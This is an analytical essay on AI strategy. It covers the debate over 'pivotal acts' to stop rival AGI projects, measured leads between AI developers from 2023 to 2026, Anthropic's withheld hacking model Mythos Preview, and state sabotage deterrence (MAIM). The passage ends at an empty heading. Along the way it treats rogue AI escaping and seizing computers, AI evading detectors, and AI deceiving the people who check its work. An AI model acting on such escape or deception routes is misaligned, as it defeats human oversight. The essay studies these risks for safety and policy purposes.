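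Critch and Wentworth never agreed on what to compare. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the effects of intending it for years beforehand. Wentworth replied that the question was which approach would do more to prevent extinction, and that Critch had only listed the problems with one of them. Wentworth believed acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for competitors' reactions, but he gave no calculation.

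A reader in the same debate raised a third possibility, asking why a project with a safe AGI had to stop the others at all. The reader suggested that it could instead help people withstand attacks, deter attackers, and use its profits and research to stay ahead. But the reader also noted that a project that spends time and money on safety may lose its lead to a less careful one, which could end up with the stronger AI.

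### A process shared among institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch described an alternative to a pivotal act. He thought the world would still need to change course, but that many institutions could bring this about through separate actions. His example was an "AI immune system", consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of EMP emitters that would disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. If one developer imposed this system on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which some companies and states designed the emitters, others built them, and each country decided to install them on its own territory.

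Critch considered this safer because the world would change piece by piece, so no single mistake would affect everything at once. He also thought it more practical, because it would cause less alarm and not require a company to hire people willing to attack others. An executive who employed such people would have to worry that one of them might leave with an AGI on a memory stick and use it against the company. Critch did not predict that the process would succeed, and he acknowledged that it would involve many hard coordination problems.

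Yudkowsky answered that the example sounded harmless only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused, who would control the weapons used against them, and whether a "world global dictatorship" would remain friendly to its citizens. He had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such measures are frightening.

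The immune system also has a technical problem. A security engineer in the discussion argued that good design can make computers much harder to attack than people suppose, but that this one would have to read traffic its attackers control. Another participant saw four possibilities:

- An imprecise detector that reacts quickly will shut down innocent computers.
- An imprecise detector that reacts slowly will miss rogue AIs.
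- A precise detector that nobody updates would have to be right about AI systems that did not exist when engineers built it.
- A precise detector that engineers keep updating gives a rogue AI more chances to attack it, including through the engineers.

The engineer added that a detector could fail without anyone hacking it, and that a false alarm would be dangerous if the response was to fire a weapon into China or Russia. But these difficulties don't favour a pivotal act, since a single project would also have to detect other projects to stop them permanently.

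Bensinger proposed a less destructive act, similar to Arbital's example of the fifty sped-up researchers. Thousands of copies of the best human thinkers would watch AGI development around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He wanted people to choose a process if it turned out to be the best option, but not to rule out acts beforehand. He worried that the essential step in a plan with many participants is hard to see among the other steps, and that committees would delay projects that might otherwise succeed.

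Bensinger's main concern was delay. In the discussion of Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he predicted that AGI would destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless a pivotal act or process was complete by then. He expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones, so he thought every unnecessary requirement would either make the careful projects fail or tempt them to cut corners on safety. He gave the example of American regulators who restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. They reduced the risk that a faulty test would harm someone, but he thought the lack of tests did much more harm.

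Consulting other institutions lengthens E in the inequality, and Bensinger assumed that L would stay the same. If those institutions include the rivals, or governments that can restrain them, L grows as well. Suppose alignment work takes 12 months, reaching agreement takes another 12, and the act takes 3. A lead of 24 months is then 3 months too short. If the same agreement holds every rival back for a year, L rises to 36 months and the project finishes with 9 months to spare. Much of the disagreement is about whether such an agreement is realistic.

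The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thought the term "pivotal act" leads people to ignore small changes that add up. One such change might be a programme with an 80 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. He gave pivotal acts, as most people on LessWrong imagined them, only about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. He thought he and Bensinger disagreed mainly about how smoothly AI would develop and how likely disaster was. Bensinger rejected the first explanation, saying that he had no general belief in sudden change but expected AGI to involve new kinds of thinking that the AI of the time lacked. He wanted people to be free to discuss both acts and processes, because he thought a taboo on discussing pivotal acts would leave humanity unprepared if it needed one.

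### Christiano's objections

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that institutions might fail badly, and wrote that the world could respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted the danger. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about even odds of rising to such a challenge, but the pandemic had made him less confident. He nevertheless called the idea of a pivotal act misguided.

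In his view, aligned AI systems could lower the risk in several ways, none of them decisive on its own. They could speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already fixed most insecure software, an escaped AI will have fewer computers to take over.

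Christiano also objected that a laboratory strong enough to restrict powerful computers throughout the world could dictate a new world order in other respects. Governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. He considered the plan toxic and thought a covert takeover would be very difficult.

This roughly gives the comparison that Wentworth had asked for. Christiano admitted that the necessary change in policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought its chances were much better than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gave humanity. If Yudkowsky was right that an AGI capable of the act would almost certainly kill everyone, pursuing the policy change might be the better choice even if it was unlikely to succeed. Christiano thought that preferring the act required extreme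 confidence about how governments work, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about them to justify that confidence.

Their technical disagreement matters just as much for the lead. Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI systems could double the speed of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. A would then shrink along with L. Yudkowsky thought that people could not safely rely on such help because they could not check it. Christiano replied that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but expected people to learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures.

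Neither of them could settle this with evidence from dangerous systems, because no such systems existed. Experience from other fields supports Christiano's view of how hard it is to check honest work, but it is weaker evidence about work by an AI that is trying to deceive the person checking it.

The later *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* recommends the term "AI defense system" over "pivotal act", partly because the older term starts unproductive political arguments. The new name doesn't specify who operates the system or how it works. But the same technical work remains, because the system still requires an aligned AI capable enough to defend the world against unaligned ones.

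### Could the plan shorten its own lead?

Soon after *AGI Ruin* appeared, a reader raised the problem that publicizing the plan could shorten the long lead it needs. If developers hear that the first to build AGI will burn everyone else's GPUs, each has one more reason to be first.

Suppose a leading project is 24 months ahead of its rival and needs 12 months for alignment and 3 for the act. If the rival learns of the plan on the day the leader completes its AGI, it must do 24 months of work in 15 to catch up before the leader finishes the act, which means working 1.6 times as fast as before. If the rival learns of the plan five years earlier, it has 75 months to do what would take 84 at its old pace, so it can catch up by working 12 per cent faster. Critch's point about holding the intention for a long time matters because a small reaction is enough if it lasts for years.

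Rivals might gain speed by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability and μ = 1, increasing enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60 per cent. The model does not include threats to destroy competitors' hardware, but such threats would plausibly increase enmity.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the effect was inevitable. He didn't recommend founding a company to carry out a pivotal act. But he argued that a developer able to stop all competing projects would have learned that AGI had arrived, that takeoff was fast, and that existing regulation had failed to prevent this. He wanted a norm that a good developer in this position should act. Such a norm need not speed up a race, he argued, because people who want to seize power will try regardless, and good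 developers should be equally happy for any other good developer to go first. He agreed that acting with an AI that might be unaligned would be very dangerous, and thought the developer should weigh that risk against the risk of waiting.

His argument corresponds to zero enmity in the race model, where nobody gains by cutting corners. It works only if developers trust one another's motives and competence. Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simple categories, but he didn't think more realistic ones would change the calculation much. Critch's objection suggests they would. Each developer may consider itself good and its competitors reckless, and a competitor's plan to destroy its hardware is unlikely to make it more trusting.

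A project would have difficulty keeping its intention secret, because its staff would have to know enough to prepare the act and some would eventually leave. Secrecy would also prevent friendly developers from standing aside, since they would not know there was a plan to support. Yudkowsky had already published the general idea, so competitors could suspect a leading project of planning an act even if it wasn't.

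The effect could be small. Developers were already competing for money, talent and prestige, and another reason to hurry may not have made them much faster. The rivals Yudkowsky feared most did not believe AGI could destroy the world, so they might also have doubted that it could destroy their GPUs. Governments would be more likely to take the threat seriously, and could respond by seizing the project or starting their own.

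There is no direct evidence of how large the effect would be. Critch reported that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to accept the philosophy of pivotal acts, so there was no case of a leading developer adopting the plan and provoking the others. He predicted how other developers would react from how people and organisations usually behave when threatened. The calculation shows only that even a modest reaction would matter.

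Critch's alternative could also shorten a project's lead. Yudkowsky had counted a demonstration among the steps that use up the remaining time, because it shows competitors what is possible. A private demonstration to a few officials would reveal less, but they might respond by funding a national project, as Yudkowsky feared. The shorter lead hardly matters if they restrain every developer instead, but if they do nothing and news of the demonstration spreads, the careful project still has to stop its rivals and has less time to do it.

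## 2023 to 2026: how far apart the leading developers have been

In 2017, Yudkowsky held that an adequate project needed a two-year lead over everyone else. The longest lead outsiders could observe between 2023 and 2026 was about a year, and by October 2026 the top three companies seemed to be only weeks apart. These estimates compare released models on benchmarks (standardised tests), so they reveal little about unreleased models.

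### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December, with better scores than GPT-4 on most of the tests Google published, and opened it to the public in February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus followed in March 2024 and also beat GPT-4's original scores. The two rivals therefore needed 11 to 12 months to match GPT-4 with a public release. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

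Meta lost control of a model much sooner. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, so the leak did not end OpenAI's lead, but it gave hobbyists and small laboratories a model they could not have afforded to train. Meta released the successor, Llama 2, openly in July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls the largest version of Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier, meaning the best models of the day.

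Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how soon a capability reaches people whom no developer can supervise. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score. The gap was widest, at 9.8 months, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 matched Claude 3 Opus.

A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with a preview of o1. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the closed models. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The drop in the gap from almost ten months to just over four is partly due to different tests, but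 another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, also found the gap smallest around the time of R1.

### The position in late 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Points can be converted roughly into time. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. At that rate, Google's 3-point gap amounts to about six weeks.

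The release dates suggest a similar gap. Gemini 4 Argon, which went on general release on 13 October, had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. But positions change quickly. Google's best score was 157 in early September, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

For open-weight models, Raschka used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He took the best open-weight model's score and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the gap had been 64 days. By this method the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight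 model, so "about three months" depends partly on when the gap is measured.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's cyber index put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 160 points in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and its GPT-5.5 of April (162). Lee and Barry (2026) based their estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on this comparison. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a somewhat smaller gap in its own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks, the older GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier, and on a long simulated attack, like those released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

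| Who trails whom | Date | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI | October 2026 | 3 points, or about six weeks | Mantell and Stewart (points only) |
| Best open-weight model behind the public closed frontier | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) behind the same frontier | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
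| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

The measured gap can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. Using 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. This may be because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, which would make followers look closer than they are.

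### How leads are lost

Publishing can narrow a developer's lead. DeepSeek released R1's weights together with a paper on how it had trained the model, so other laboratories could run R1 and copy the method. A company that is behind has little to lose by publishing. A leader has more to lose, but it cannot stop a follower from publishing something that helps everyone else.

People also take knowledge with them when they leave, without needing to steal any files. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and by October 2026 the two companies shared first place on Epoch AI's index. In 2023, two of the researchers who built LLaMA left Meta and founded Mistral in Paris with a colleague from DeepMind. Within months, Mistral was releasing open-weight models that competed with Meta's.

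A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then used them to train the smallest LLaMA model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and behaved much like the OpenAI model in a small informal comparison. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations come from competitors and don't establish how much of the followers' progress came from copying. Distillation requires access to the better model's answers, so a company can largely prevent it by keeping the model internal.

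Theft has no such limit. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Carelessness can have similar effects. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed 512,000 lines of its source code shortly before it announced its most capable hacking model. The code was for its programming tool, Claude Code, and did not include a model's weights. The LLaMA leak is the clearer example of what Yudkowsky feared, because the people who downloaded those weights had the model itself.

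Even if nothing leaks, a capability becomes cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

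On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. These figures cover only the cost of running a model, and a project that wants to catch up must also train one or obtain it from someone else. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, though, running costs determine who can use it and how many copies they can afford. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

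### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. It gave eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software first, and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

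This case is the closest since 2023 to the use of a lead that the pivotal-act plan called for. A developer believed it was ahead in a dangerous capability, withheld the model, and tried to make the world safer before others caught up. The case gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts and how much a developer can do with it, though it was not a pivotal act because it didn't stop anyone from building anything.

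#### How large the lead was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend predicted (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was therefore closer to four months than seven, and the two intervals overlap.

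Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for far more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

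#### When rivals caught up

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was close. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. By mid-May, outside testers considered a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

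This turned out to be too simple, because some of the early tests had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. With so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 3 could be luck, but Epoch AI's larger set of benchmarks also puts Mythos Preview ahead. By October, GPT-6 Astra had 171 points on the cyber index and Mythos Preview had 165. OpenAI therefore took between a few weeks and six months to catch up, depending on the test, and even the longest of these gaps is at the short end of Anthropic's estimate.

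Open-weight models took longer. In June the newsletter Risky Business News argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could still confine such capabilities to well-meaning users. But according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, the best open-weight model of that month was significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was still five points short of Mythos Preview. The restriction had therefore served some purpose, but a weaker model can also do harm. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

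#### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 such projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and users then had to install the update.

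The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs odd, and complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic answered part of this in its own report, explaining that developers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and that most of that time remained. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He could be right about that given Epoch AI's evidence, but the same evidence shows that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting them.

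Anthropic wrote in the May report that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with new safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public had gone nine weeks without a model of this class, so even a flaw reported on the first day was still within its 90-day period. Anthropic reserved the less restricted version for approved users, and in October it opened wider access to qualified security professionals.

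That month also brought a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as part of a steep rise in known vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off, while more people and money went into repairs. Such a rise is ambiguous evidence, because defenders also report more flaws when they search harder.

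### Public models and internal ones

The gaps described so far depend on when companies chose to release their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from one of them. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted future ones to stay inside the companies permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

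The lead between the models that exist can differ from the lead between those on sale:

actual lead = gap between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

The delay is the time between a company having a model and releasing it. Suppose a rival's public model matches the leader's after 1.5 months. If the leader held its model for five months before release and the rival held its model for one, the actual lead was 5.5 months. If the leader held its model for one month and the rival for five, the rival was 2.5 months ahead. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. His method would not have counted Mythos Preview while it was restricted. If companies stop releasing their best models, their public scores will become a poorer guide to who is ahead.

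Test scores are also weak evidence of who could cause or prevent a catastrophe. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside them. Tests that are too easy can also hide a lead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, and only harder tests showed a difference between them.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. According to Epoch AI's count of chip imports, in Bogaart and colleagues' newsletter, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese developer whose model matched an American one might therefore have far fewer copies working on research, attack or defence. Smuggling reduces that difference somewhat. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion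 worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

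## Which steps of the plan fail when several developers arrive together

In 2026, the gaps between developers ranged from about six weeks among the top developers to about seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity, far shorter than the two-year lead Yudkowsky wanted in 2017. The plan relied on a lead so that the project could align its AGI while everyone else held back, keep its methods secret, gain a power that nobody else had, and then decide alone how anyone could use AGI. A short lead harms some of these steps more than others.

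### Time to align the AGI

The plan requires the project's lead to be longer than the alignment work and the act combined. If the alignment work takes 12 months, which is Yudkowsky's minimum, and the act takes an illustrative 3 months, the lead must be more than 15 months.

Yudkowsky expected a project that became secretive too late to have a three-month lead, which is also roughly how far the best open-weight model trailed the public closed models in December 2026. The pivotal act alone would take all three months, so the project would fail even if alignment took no time. With a seven-month lead, the project would have four months left for alignment and would have to complete it more than three times as fast as Yudkowsky assumed.

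| Lead | Time left for alignment if the act takes 3 months | Speed-up needed if only alignment gets faster | Speed-up needed if alignment and the act both get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | None | No speed-up is enough | More than 10 times |
| 3 months | None | No speed-up is enough | More than 5 times |
| 7 months | 4 months | More than 3 times | More than 2.1 times |
| 24 months | 21 months | None needed | None needed |

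The project's own AI might provide such a speed-up, but its rival will have AI that is nearly as good. Suppose this lets the rival close a seven-month gap in three and a half months. If the act still takes three months, alignment has to fit into half a month, which means working more than 24 times as fast. AI help improves the project's position only if it speeds up alignment and the act more than it speeds up the rival's research.

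Three months may also be optimistic for an act that depends on other people. Some maintainers of open-source software, for example, could not keep up with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. As for alignment, Bensinger wrote in the 2022 discussion of Yudkowsky's six conditions that MIRI's leaders considered their research programmes too slow for the time left before AGI. That is evidence about people doing one kind of alignment research. AI might do better, but nobody has shown that it can cut the work to a third.

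### Restraint by everyone who has caught up

Once the lead has run out, the probability that nobody launches a dangerous AGI is at most the probability that the least careful project refrains. Suppose five projects decide independently, and four of them each refrain with probability 0.95 and the fifth with probability 0.5. The average is 0.86, but the probability that all five refrain is only 0.41. Raising the four careful projects to 0.99 increases that probability to 0.48, while raising only the fifth to 0.8 increases it to 0.65.

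A leading project can make itself more careful, but it has little influence over the fifth project unless it can stop that project. MIRI once had some reason to hope that there would be few such projects. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Bensinger reasoned that if AGI came soon, fewer important newcomers would have time to enter the field, and the existing developers would have more influence. MIRI therefore put more effort into its relations with groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI. But Anthropic, one of the leading developers of 2026, did not exist yet.

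Competition can also make a careful actor reckless. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that puts its own survival first and considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead, despite a 10 per cent risk of human extinction.

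In the 2017 plan, nobody was supposed to face this choice, because the leader had a head start. If several developers are a few months apart, each has to make it, knowing that the others are making it too.

### Secrecy

Developers that reach similar capabilities at about the same time have mostly discovered, read or copied the same methods. Secrecy then protects only the leader's latest improvements and its trained model, so it can prolong a lead but not create one. The model is still worth guarding, because a thief would avoid the cost of training it.

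It may be impossible to guard the model against theft by a state. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

If a project kept its results secret, rivals would have more reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide the existence of a superintelligence project, because rivals can watch its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Rivals might therefore know that the project was close to success but be unable to keep pace by stealing its results. Extreme security would also concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

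### Exclusive power and the threat of sabotage

Even with an aligned AGI, the leading project has to overcome anyone who doesn't want to be stopped. A rival a few months behind has an AI that is nearly as capable. The rival can use that AI to defend its computers, work out how the leader's pivotal act is meant to succeed, or attempt a similar act. It can also attack before the leader is ready.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning. A state with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Those rivals could not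 rely on its promises of peaceful use, just as Russia would not rely on America's. They would therefore threaten to disable the project, and they probably could, since advanced AI depends on fragile supply chains and on huge data centres that are hard to hide.

Sabotage could range from covert interference to open attacks on infrastructure, and a state might start with milder measures to give its rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone would keep each side from trying to dominate the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a deterrence regime may arise by default. It adds that a state might also sabotage a rival's project because it expects the AI to be misaligned, even if it doesn't fear the rival's intentions.

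A pivotal act that shuts down all other projects would look like the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resist. Even if the project only wanted to prevent a catastrophe, its rivals would lose the ability to build AGI and would have to trust whoever commanded the project's AGI. The plan also gives them time to respond, because the project keeps a dangerous AGI for at least a year before it acts.

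This adds a second condition to the inequality. If rivals need D months to discover the project and disable it, the project has to satisfy both

A + E < L and A + E < D

If a project needs 12 months for alignment and 3 for the pivotal act, it must avoid discovery or survive attack for more than 15 months. Even with a 24-month lead, it would fail if a rival disabled it in month 6.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger. Its nuclear-armed adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might hide its progress, but they think this is unlikely to work. Or the adversaries might expect to win the race themselves, in which case it would be too close for anyone to have time for safety. For a pivotal act, this means a long lead provokes an attack, while a short one leaves too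 little time for alignment. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly went to war. War games show what players find plausible, which is weaker evidence than how governments have behaved.

#### Would states really do it?

Critics of MAIM doubt that a rival would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is about the last point at which a state could react. A model built for programming may also be good at AI research, so a foreign government would struggle to tell ordinary progress from the forbidden kind. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the plan is circular,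 because the threat of sabotage is supposed to force rivals to accept inspections, and states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress will be harder to observe than MAIM assumes.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined project. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and computers spread across many sites are hard to disable at once. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two sets of tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, one of them based on the *AI 2027* scenario, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that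 this is a small sample.

A rival, however, may only need to delay a project to prevent its pivotal act. Sabotage that sets a project back seven months erases a seven-month lead, and the project is unlikely to finish aligning its AGI while somebody is damaging its equipment.

Wildeford and Delaney question whether states would dare to sabotage a rival's project. An American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also still regard training an AI as normal business and attacking a data centre as an outrage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, argue that a state threatened with sabotage may as well refuse to give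 in, because giving in would certainly end its project and the sabotage might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even if a state facing sabotage kept going, it would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did. They also argue that much of the criticism applies to any race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

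The critics who doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace have the better case, because so much depends on what each government can see and believe. But even if they are right, this does little to help a pivotal act. The act becomes easier only if rivals fail to notice what is happening or don't dare to respond, which Wildeford and Delaney consider possible. If rivals misjudge the situation and attack anyway, the leader loses its project and might start a war.

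### One veto or several

In the 2017 plan, the operators of the only AGI needed a veto over every later use of AGI, because their system could not have defended itself against a superintelligence that somebody else released. The veto would have protected the stable period in which people work out what they want.

When several developers have AGI, any of them can end the stable period by launching an unsafe system, and any of them may be able to block a plan to prevent this. Such a plan needs either everyone's agreement or enough force to proceed without it. The leading project therefore loses its sole control over whether an unsafe system is launched as soon as a second project catches up. An agreement among the developers can replace that control, but they have to keep to it for as long as the stable period lasts.

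Losing the single veto has some benefit, since Yudkowsky himself feared what its holders might do. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would give its controllers the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier. If two or more groups hold AGI, each has some means of resisting the others. But this protects better against a tyrant than against an accident, because an accident requires only one group to lose control of its AI.

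### Could a few months be enough?

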